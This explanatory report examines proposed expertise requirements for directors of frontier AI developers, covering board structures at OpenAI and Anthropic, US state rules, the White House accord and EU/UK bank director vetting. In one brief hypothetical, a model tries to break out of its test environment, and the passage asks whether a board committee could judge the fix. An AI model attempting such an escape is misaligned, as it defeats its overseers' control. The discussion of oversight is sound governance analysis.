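# Fitness and expertise requirements for directors of frontier AI developers

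## What boards of frontier AI developers do and who sits on them

Fitness and expertise requirements for directors are rules about who may sit on a company's board, based on criteria such as character, available time or knowledge of the business. Bank regulators have applied such rules for years. Some writers now propose them for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Directors of OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would have to show competence in AI safety, technology or risk management, individually or as a group. The effect of these rules would depend on who the directors are now and what they do.

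### What a board decides

A board of directors is the small group of people with final authority over a company. In a 2023 account of its own governance, Anthropic described the default arrangement, in which stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, the board selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. Executives run the company day to day, and some of them also sit on the board. Non-executive directors have no management job, and independent directors also have no tie to the company that could compromise their judgment. Boards assign subjects such as the accounts, executive pay or safety to committees of a few directors, who either report back to the full board or decide on its behalf.

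The most consequential power of an AI developer's board is the ordinary one of choosing the chief executive. OpenAI's board used it in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned within days. Boards also have a say over the safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what protections it must have before it proceeds. The versions of Anthropic's framework from 2023 to 2025 required board approval for any change. Boards mostly review decisions to release new models rather than make them. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, left release decisions to the company's leadership and gave the board the right to reverse them.

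A director who is uneasy about a release will usually be judging it from test results and a recommendation that staff have prepared. The main reason to require expertise is that someone has to notice when the recommendation does not follow from the results.

### What US law asks of directors

Company law in the United States is state law, and most large companies incorporate in Delaware. Directors of Delaware companies owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to pay attention afterwards. Courts find a breach of this duty only where directors were grossly negligent, and most company charters waive money damages even then. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own and to act in good faith.

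Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have read the duty of loyalty to require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious compliance problems to their attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee and no regular process for food safety. The ruling did not depend on whether any director understood microbiology, and a board of laypeople with a working food safety committee would have been in a much stronger position.

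Delaware does not generally require directors to have expertise in a particular subject. Section 141(b) of its corporation law requires a director to be a natural person and lets a company add qualifications in its charter or bylaws. An AI developer incorporated there could therefore adopt an expertise requirement without a new statute.

The law lets directors rely on others instead of requiring them to be experts. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. It also covers reliance on outside advisers, provided the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's professional or expert competence. A director who knows nothing about machine learning can therefore vote for a release in good-faith reliance on the safety team's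 report and be protected from liability.

Section 141(e) addresses directors' liability when they rely on officers and employees, but it does not ensure that directors catch mistakes. Those officers and employees are also the people whom the directors oversee. The section can be read as an argument against expertise requirements, since boards can hire knowledge, as they do for tax or litigation, and keep their seats for people with good judgment. However, an outside adviser helps only if somebody on the board sees the need for a second opinion and can frame the question.

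OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form allows a board to pursue stockholders' financial interests together with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic acknowledged that only stockholders, not the other people affected, have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Its trust is supposed to fill this gap.

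### OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has authority over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and under conditions agreed with the California attorney general in 2025, it can halt a model release.

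Zico Kolter chairs the committee. When he joined the board in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) introduced him as head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and said it had chosen him for his research. He had developed early methods to build deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, and in 2023 his team found automated ways to get past the safeguards of large language models. The other directors on the committee were then Taylor, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. A month later, OpenAI reorganised the committee with Kolter as chair and without Altman or Taylor.

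In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model using people's judgments of its answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

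Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* put him on the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation lists him as a member of its own board and a non-voting observer on the company's. The Foundation made the appointment, so its account should take precedence. An observer can normally hear the discussion and read the papers. Kolter held the same two roles when the present structure took effect in October 2025. If that has not changed, neither of the two AI safety researchers on the Foundation's board has a vote on the board of the company that trains the models. They influence the company through the SSC and through the Foundation's control of it.

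### Anthropic

Anthropic has a seven-seat board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special Class T share, whose main power is to elect and remove directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects. The trust also advises the company. The reporter Cory Weinberg, citing one unnamed person, writes that trustees often attend board meetings.

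Sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026). The trust should have five members but had four on 21 October 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported the latest appointment. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and the newest trustee.

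The trust was entitled to a majority of Anthropic's board seats, but in early October it had only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter as it stood then, reports that common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The chief executive was entitled to break a tie. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* listed the same six directors shortly before the company went public.

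Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus dated 17 November, states on the cover that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the only source with a breakdown by seat, the trust elects three directors directly, other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh, whose appointment or removal needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics is an aggregator and gets the founders' percentage slightly wrong, so its breakdown calls for some caution, though the word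 "generally" in the prospectus leaves room for such an exception. If the breakdown is right, the trust's majority depends on a committee it does not control.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on that committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that Nasdaq allows this because the trust elects most of the board. That makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from the usual rule that independent directors handle nominations. Hastings is the lead independent director. A safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell.

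At Anthropic, a requirement that applied only to directors would not cover the trustees who choose most of them or the founders who choose the rest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's first public filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that they and employees together can overrule the trust.

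### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large US developers are each part of a much bigger business, whose board has final authority. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. Meta develops its models within the company that runs Facebook and Instagram. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so the board of a rocket and satellite company has final authority over xAI. Two of these boards also answer to a dominant stockholder. Weinberg reports that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, and that SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026.

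A legislator would have to choose whether to apply the requirements to the parent company's board or the AI subsidiary's. An Alphabet director who understands model evaluations still has to spend most meetings on other business. A subsidiary's directors could all be specialists, but the parent can replace them at will.

### Backgrounds

The table sorts directors and trustees by the main field of their careers, based on the companies' announcements where these give a biography. OpenAI names marked "2024" come from the August 2024 SSC list. People marked "2025" were on the Foundation's board when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Either group may have changed since.

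| Background | OpenAI Foundation board | Anthropic board | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Zico Kolter; Paul Christiano | none | none |
| Other technical | Bret Taylor (software); Adam D'Angelo (software, 2024) | Dario Amodei (AI research; chief executive) | Christopher Stubbs (astrophysics) |
| Security | Paul Nakasone (former head of the National Security Agency, 2024) | none | Richard Fontaine (national security policy) |
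| Finance | Adebayo Ogunlesi (infrastructure investment, 2025) | Yasmin Razavi (venture capital); Chris Liddell (former finance chief) | Ben Bernanke (economics, central banking) |
| Law | Nicole Seligman (2024) | none | none |
| Other | Sam Altman (start-ups; chief executive, 2024); Sue Desmond-Hellmann (medicine, philanthropy, 2025) | Daniela Amodei (operations and policy; president); Reed Hastings (Netflix co-founder); Vas Narasimhan (medicine, pharmaceuticals) | Neil Buddy Shah (global health) |

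Some of these placements are debatable. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, and could equally be placed in the first row. His sister was vice-president of safety and policy at OpenAI, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*. But both are executives, and a requirement meant to improve oversight of management would achieve little if it counted the managers' own knowledge.

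None of Anthropic's non-executive directors or trustees has a career in AI safety research. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is intended to have, and the trust did have it in 2023, when Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five trustees. Mowshowitz writes that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. That seems fair given the names, though one seat was open in October. Choosing trustees without that background may also be defensible, since the trust's main task is to pick directors, and a former central banker may do that as well as a machine learning researcher.

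The same defence is harder to make for the safety and risk committee, which deals with the risk itself. Anthropic (2026) described Liddell as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a former White House deputy chief of staff. Narasimhan is a physician and the chief executive of Novartis, and Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He has probably spent more time than most AI researchers deciding whether a product is safe enough to release. He would easily meet a requirement for experience in managing dangerous products, but might not meet one for knowledge of how AI models fail.

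## What has been proposed for AI developers' directors and what current rules require

Anyone drafting a requirement for AI developers' directors has to decide whom it covers, what it tests, who judges candidates and when, and what happens to a candidate who fails. A rule that directors must be "qualified" could mean that a regulator interviews every nominee, or that the board records once a year that it considers itself competent.

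### The five choices

A requirement can cover every director, the members of one committee, or only that committee's chair. It could also extend to people who choose directors, such as Anthropic's trustees. Covering a single committee requires fewer experts, who are scarce, but the rest of the board can outvote the committee unless it can act alone.

A fitness test for directors can cover character, independence, available time or knowledge. AI developers may find it hard to recruit directors who are both independent and knowledgeable, because the people who know a developer's models best have usually worked for it or for a competitor. An outsider starts out independent but has to learn about the models, often from the managers under review.

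The drafter of a competence requirement also has to say what kind of competence counts. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter telling the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". That board included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. The employees asked for Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, as directors. A test of AI knowledge would not have settled their complaint, which was mainly about judgment and the handling of the dismissal. Many of the employees also had jobs and shares at stake.

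The body that vets candidates could be the board itself, an industry group or a regulator, and it can act before or after an appointment. Under prior approval, which UK supervisors require for the chairs of banks, a director may not take office until the vetting body agrees. Vetting after appointment fills seats faster but may let an unsuitable director vote in the meantime. Because AI changes quickly, a director who passed three years ago may no longer understand the tests that staff run.

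A director who doesn't meet the requirements could lose the seat, or the company could be fined or merely have to publish an explanation. The rule also has to specify how the board works while a seat is empty, such as whether a committee that must have three experts can still block a release after one resigns. Anthropic's trust left one of its board seats vacant for at least four months in 2026, so this would come up in practice.

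The table shows how one proposal and four existing rules or commitments handle these choices. Fan and Nguyen propose a mandatory safety committee. Two of the four existing entries date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and accepted parallel conditions from Delaware, which the Delaware Department of Justice lists in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The other two are the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for large AI developers, and the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

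| | Whom it covers | What it tests | Who decides | When | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Nguyen's proposal | All three members of a safety committee | AI safety expertise; independence | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| California memorandum | Most of the company's board; the SSC chair; directors on both boards | Independence; separation of the two boards; attendance at training | The company's board, for independence | Yearly for training | Disputes go to court in San Francisco |
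| Delaware conditions | The SSC chair and at least one other Foundation director | Separation of the two boards | Unspecified in the state's summary | Within a year of the restructuring | Unspecified in the state's summary |
| SB 53, framework provisions | No named role | Nothing about individuals | The developer, in its own framework | Yearly review of the framework | Civil penalty for breaking the framework |
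| White House accord | Members of one board committee | Independence | The company | Unspecified | None |

### A committee made up of AI safety experts

Of these, only Fan and Nguyen's proposal would require directors to know anything about AI. The two law professors want states to amend their corporate law so that every AI startup must have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and AI safety experts, recruited from universities, AI labs and the private sector.

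Fan and Nguyen's evidence that current structures fail comes largely from resignations. Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and both left in May 2024. Other staff who had worked on safety or spoken up about it left around the same time. Fan and Nguyen infer that nonprofit control of the company was not working. They may be right, but the departures are weak evidence about directors' expertise. The staff said they left because they believed OpenAI had repeatedly failed to address their concerns. A lay committee that interviewed every departing safety researcher might have learned this as readily as a committee of experts.

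Fan and Nguyen model their committee on those of listed companies, and they describe an audit committee as having at least one financial expert. The federal rule they cite only requires a company to disclose whether it has such an expert and, if it does not, to explain why. They would require three experts on their committee, but they do not explain why one would be too few.

The committee would keep up with AI's risks and benefits to the company, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits, relying on in-house and outside experts. Its members would therefore mostly judge other people's technical work. That is a good reason to want some expertise on the committee, though a person can often recognise a badly designed evaluation without being able to build a better one. Fan and Nguyen do not list a power to stop a release among the committee's duties, so in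 that respect it would be weaker than OpenAI's SSC.

To help startups find candidates, they suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of US venture investors, could publish a list of interested researchers on its website. Researchers would add themselves to the list, and the association represents investors whose interests the committee might have to oppose. The proposal does not define "AI safety expert" or name anyone to check whether a candidate is one, so a startup could probably appoint any well-regarded machine learning researcher and declare the requirement met.

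Applied strictly, Fan and Nguyen's membership rule would disqualify Anthropic's current safety and risk committee, which has two members and no AI safety researcher. It would also exclude security specialists such as Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency, even though the proposal is headed "Security and Safety" and protecting a model from theft is a large part of the job.

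Using state corporate law is also difficult because US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company incorporated to questions about its board, wherever it has its offices. Delaware would have to pass the amendment for it to bind OpenAI or Anthropic, and a company that disliked it could reincorporate in Nevada or Texas. The word "startups" also makes it unclear whether the rule would apply to Alphabet, Meta or a newly listed Anthropic.

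### Risk governance and licensing

Other proposals aim to improve the information directors receive or the company's practices, without changing how directors are chosen. Jonas Schuett, who studies risk governance at AI developers, published two such papers in 2023. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, he applied a standard corporate model in which managers are responsible for handling risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, he argued for auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

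Even the best-qualified director cannot act on a test result that nobody passes on, and Schuett's approach addresses this problem. But the board still needs someone who can tell a serious finding in an audit report from a technicality, so Schuett's approach and an expertise requirement complement each other. If a legislator had to start with one, the auditors seem the better choice because they would be useful to almost any board, while an expert director without reliable information would be guessing.

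A regulator that licensed AI developers could vet a developer's directors when it applied for a licence. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023 proposed a licensing body and tied the licence to a developer's programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, but did not propose vetting directors. Under those terms, a regulator would have no clear ground for refusing a company because its directors could not understand its test results.

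### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The most detailed official terms for an AI developer's directors come from charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it restructured. The memorandum with California, dated 27 October 2025, contains these terms on directors:

- Clause 2 gives the OpenAI Foundation's board sole power to appoint the company's directors, along with the power to remove them.
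- Clause 5 requires the Foundation's directors to support its mission and to act with loyalty and care.
- Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The same limit applies to SSC members.
- Clause 9 keeps the SSC at the Foundation and gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
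- Clause 10 bars the SSC chair from the company's board, but lets the chair attend all its board and committee meetings and receive the information its directors get.
- Clause 11 confirms that the SSC can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Clause 14 requires at least one "current" Foundation director besides the SSC chair to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.
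- Clause 15 requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board, which itself determines who is independent.
- Clause 16 reserves the company's committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance for independent directors.
- Clause 21 requires people who sit on both boards to take annual training in the duties they owe to each.

None of the clauses requires a director to know anything about AI, safety or risk management. This matters most for clause 11, because the committee can stop a release that has passed every threshold only if it concludes that the thresholds or the tests behind them are inadequate, which is a highly technical judgment. The California Attorney General secured the committee's power to stop such releases but left the Foundation to find people who can use it. Clause 10 names Kolter as the chair at the time of the restructuring, so an expert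 led the committee when the terms took effect, but the clause sets no qualifications for his successor.

The training in clause 21 covers legal duties. The company's chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company helps train the people who oversee it. This is probably harmless for a course on the law, but it would be a poor model for technical training, where directors need to question the company's view of its own risks.

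California's oversight also focuses on structure. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, and 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain transactions and charter changes. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review material transactions. No clause requires notice of a change in the SSC's membership, so the Foundation could replace both of its AI safety researchers without telling California first.

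Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced her conditions a day later. They match California's on the appointment of directors, the priority of the mission and the SSC's powers. The Delaware Department of Justice's list does not include an expertise condition, the independent majority or the annual training. It does include advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a wholesale change of the SSC's members.

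Delaware and California word one condition differently. Delaware requires that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC chair, not sit on the company's board. Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the company's, appear to satisfy this. California's wording refers to "current" directors, so Christiano may not count there if that means people who were already directors when OpenAI signed.

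This approach would be harder to use with other developers. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are all of humanity. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are business corporations with no charitable parent, so a state could not obtain similar terms from them merely by reviewing a restructuring.

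### State AI laws and the EU code

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out the rest. The company can decide whether those practices involve the board and what its directors need to know.

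This vague item could still give a voluntary requirement some force, because a developer that wrote a qualification for directors into its framework would have to comply with it or risk a civil penalty. If the developer made a material change to the framework, the California Legislature would require it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. These obligations also give a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

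The law's whistleblower provisions also require large developers to set up a channel for anonymous reports of catastrophic danger and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These reports are harder to assess than normal board papers because they may contradict what management has told the board, and the directors then have to judge who is right.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws for frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The argument also applies to director qualifications. A list of required knowledge drafted in 2020 would probably have omitted how users get past a chatbot's safeguards, the subject of some of Kolter's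 best-known work. Legislators could avoid this by requiring competence in general terms and letting the vetting body update the details, but that would give that body a lot of discretion.

KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, disclose the amount and submit to independent verification. These duties fall on the company, which could meet them whoever sits on its board.

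The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls on signatories to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The word "suitable" could be read to include competence, but it doesn't set a specific standard for individual directors to meet.

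Published ratings of safety frameworks have a similar focus on structure. In its 2025 ratings, the nonprofit SaferAI scored board-level oversight by checking for a board committee, and for other bodies outside management, that oversee decisions involving risk. A developer could earn these points with a committee of laypeople. Raters could try an expertise criterion at little risk, since they can revise their scoring every year and a bad score does not remove any director from the board.

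### The White House accord and the federal bills

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories committed their companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight.

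The board commitment, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee receives reports from the control teams and auditors and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify. The clause does not specify what committee members should know, yet they have to judge whether a fix has worked. For example, if an auditor finds that a model tried to break out of its test environment and engineers reply that they have retrained it, the committee has to decide whether the new tests would catch the behaviour if it remained.

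The clause does not define independence either. This is a particular weakness at Meta and SpaceX, where directors with no ties to management may still owe their seats to a chief executive who controls the votes. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to oversee compliance, so each company can interpret its commitment as it likes.

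The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress did so, it could add a qualification for committee members in a sentence or two, and companies would already have the committees. That would be a much smaller step than vetting whole boards.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic under which outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, regularly review each covered developer and its models, and report within 72 hours any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. CNA also reports that a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before the House.

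Registered evaluators could supply much of the technical judgment that a lay board lacks, and they could report a danger to the government when the board preferred to wait. They would help less with the everyday decisions left to directors, such as how much to spend on safety research or whether to delay a release over a serious but not imminent risk. Baker Botts expects the bill to override some state AI laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A rule on who may sit on a board does not clearly fall into any of these categories, so Delaware could probably still adopt one.

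## How EU and UK supervisors approve bank directors

No government official checks whether a frontier AI developer's directors understand what they oversee. Supervisors of large banks in the euro area make this kind of check more than 1,500 times a year. Suppose a large bank wants to appoint a computer science professor as a non-executive director. She specialises in cybersecurity, has run a large university department and has never worked in finance.

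### The candidate at a euro-area bank

Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive, which the EU (2013) adopted after the financial crisis, requires bank directors to have a good reputation, enough time, and the knowledge, skills and experience their duties call for. Each member state writes these requirements into its own law. Clifford Chance's *CRD6 new EU rules for bank senior managers and governance* (2024) explains that the directive did not specify how or when supervisors had to assess a director until it was revised in 2024. Two EU agencies, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), filled much of the gap with joint guidelines in 2017. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the 112 most significant banks, has its own guide.

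The bank first assesses the professor's suitability itself. It then sends the national supervisor a questionnaire, her curriculum vitae and its written assessment. The EBA (2026) has drafted binding standards for the minimum content of all three. The national supervisor reviews the file with the ECB, which makes the decision for significant banks.

The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) has five criteria:

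- Experience, which covers both practical work and theoretical knowledge of banking.
- Reputation, including criminal and regulatory proceedings.
- Conflicts of interest and independence of mind. A candidate can have no financial tie to the bank and still be unlikely to challenge its chief executive.
- Time commitment, alongside legal limits on the number of directorships.
- Collective suitability, or what she adds to the knowledge of the board as a whole.

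The ECB starts by presuming that candidates who have served a certain number of years have enough experience, unless something in the file suggests otherwise.

| Post | Experience the ECB presumes to be enough |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Ten recent years in banking or financial services, much of it in senior management |
| Other executive director | Five recent years in senior management in banking or financial services |
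| Board chair | Ten recent years of relevant work, much of it in senior management, and substantial theoretical knowledge of banking |
| Other non-executive director | Three recent years in high-level management, and theoretical knowledge of banking |

Academic posts can count as experience for non-executives, so the professor's years as head of department may help her. Her lack of banking theory is a bigger problem. Missing the threshold does not disqualify her, but the supervisor will assess her more closely. The bank can then argue that the board needs a cybersecurity specialist and offer to train her in the basics of banking.

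The thresholds make thousands of assessments manageable and let banks identify in advance which candidates will be easy cases. They are also a mild form of credentialism. An executive who made bad loans for ten years gets the same presumption in his favour as one who avoided them, unless his record raises a question under another criterion.

The ECB can also interview candidates, and it routinely interviews new chief executives and chairs of the most important banks. It should normally decide within four months. If it pauses this period to wait for missing information, the joint guidelines reproduced by Better Regulation (2021) set a maximum of six months from the start.

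The ECB can approve the professor, refuse her, or approve her with conditions or obligations. A condition is a step she or the bank must take for the approval to stand, such as giving up another post. An obligation is also binding, but failing to meet it does not automatically undo the approval. The ECB can also make recommendations, which are not binding.

### Assessment before or after the appointment

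Member states differ on whether a new director can start work before the supervisor decides. Some require the assessment first. In others, as PwC Legal describes, the director takes up the post and the bank notifies the supervisor within two weeks. If the supervisor then objects, it has to have a sitting director removed.

The 2024 revision of the directive narrowed this difference for large banks. In countries that assess directors after they start, these banks must now apply at least 30 working days before an executive director or the chair of the board starts. The draft guidelines in ESMA's *Consultation Paper on revised joint Guidelines on the assessment of the suitability* (2026) also provide for an "enhanced dialogue" between supervisor and bank in those countries. The supervisor does not have to reach a decision before the person starts, so the early application falls short of full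 prior approval. The requirement also does not cover ordinary non-executive directors such as the professor, who could still vote for months before the ECB finished assessing her.

Doubts about a director can also arise after approval, for example when prosecutors charge her or a bank she used to run collapses. The ECB can then reassess her and, if necessary, remove her. In 2021 it carried out 17 reassessments, according to Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers*. It removed nobody, but eight of the managers resigned before it had finished. Banks had reported the new facts in only five of the 17 cases, although they have a legal duty to do so. An AI developer that promised to monitor its own directors would probably not do better.

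### The same candidate at a UK bank

The UK divides bank supervision between the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Under section 59 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a bank may not let anyone perform a "senior management function" until the regulators approve them. These functions include the roles of chief executive and other top managers, but only some non-executive directors: the chair of the board, the chairs of the main committees and the senior independent director, who leads the other non-executives in dealing with problems involving the chair.

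The professor would not need approval to serve as an ordinary director. The bank would assess her fitness itself and notify the PRA. If the bank wanted her to chair its risk committee, it would have to apply for approval. It would first check her criminal record, get references from her previous employers and satisfy itself that she was fit for the job. Its application would include a statement of her responsibilities. The regulators would then consider her honesty and reputation, her competence and her financial soundness.

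The UK has no equivalent of the ECB's table of years of experience. In *PS12/26* (2026), a policy statement on the first round of recent reforms, the PRA clarified that it takes account of approvals in other countries and of earlier senior roles. One respondent warned that too sharp a distinction between candidates with and without such experience could create a "closed shop". The PRA replied that there is no single right background. Rewarding experience as a director of a frontier AI developer would be even riskier, since so few people have any.

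The law gives UK regulators three months to decide on an application, but they are usually much faster. The PRA cut its median time from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. FCA figures published in April 2026 show that the PRA decided 98% of applications within two months and the FCA decided 94.7%. The government plans to make two months the legal limit. A bank that unexpectedly loses a senior manager can fill the post temporarily without approval. Since April 2026, it has had 12 weeks to submit an application, whereas before it needed the regulators' decision within that time.

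To refuse a candidate, a UK regulator issues a warning notice and then a decision notice, which the candidate or the bank can challenge before a tribunal. Attaching a condition or a time limit to an approval has required the same notices. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says regulators seldom use either because the notices carry a stigma. The government intends to let firms apply for conditional or time-limited approval, which would avoid the notices. The ECB, by contrast, attached 149 binding conditions and obligations in 2025.

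After appointing a senior manager, the bank must keep checking her fitness, and the regulators can withdraw approval, fine her or ban her from the industry. They can also hold her responsible for a breach in her area if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This "duty of responsibility" has not produced any cases, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, although the regime is ten years old. The duty may still make senior managers more careful. Firms also told the government that the UK's rules on individual accountability deter candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States, where most frontier AI developers would be recruiting.

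### The 2026 reforms

On 22 October 2026 the UK's PRA and FCA proposed that banks should only have to notify them of several appointments that currently need approval, including the chairs of the risk, audit and remuneration committees and the senior independent director. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* reports that the chair of the board, the chief executive, and the heads of finance and risk would still need approval. So would the head of operations, because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents.

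The table compares how supervisors treat three kinds of non-executive director. The euro-area column describes a large bank in a country that assesses directors after appointment.

| Seat | Large euro-area bank | UK bank today | UK bank under the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the board | Application at least 30 working days before starting | Approval before starting | Approval before starting |
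| Chair of the risk committee | Assessment after starting | Approval before starting | Notification |
| Other non-executive director | Assessment after starting | Notification | Notification |

The PRA's proposals would cut applications for approval by about 43%, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). The regulators plan to publish final rules by the end of June 2027 and to apply them about six months later. They first need Parliament to pass the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had reached the House of Commons by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The existing rules apply until the new ones take effect.

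A bank would still have to assess a notified director, and the regulators could insist on approval where they had serious concerns about its governance. Critics doubt that these safeguards are enough. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* quotes lawyers who warned that the reforms could let unsuitable people into senior roles. A minority of respondents to the government's consultation worried about losing the regulators' objectivity and that firms might make unsuitable appointments under pressure, for example from a parent company's headquarters. A similar worry would apply to an AI subsidiary whose parent picks its directors.

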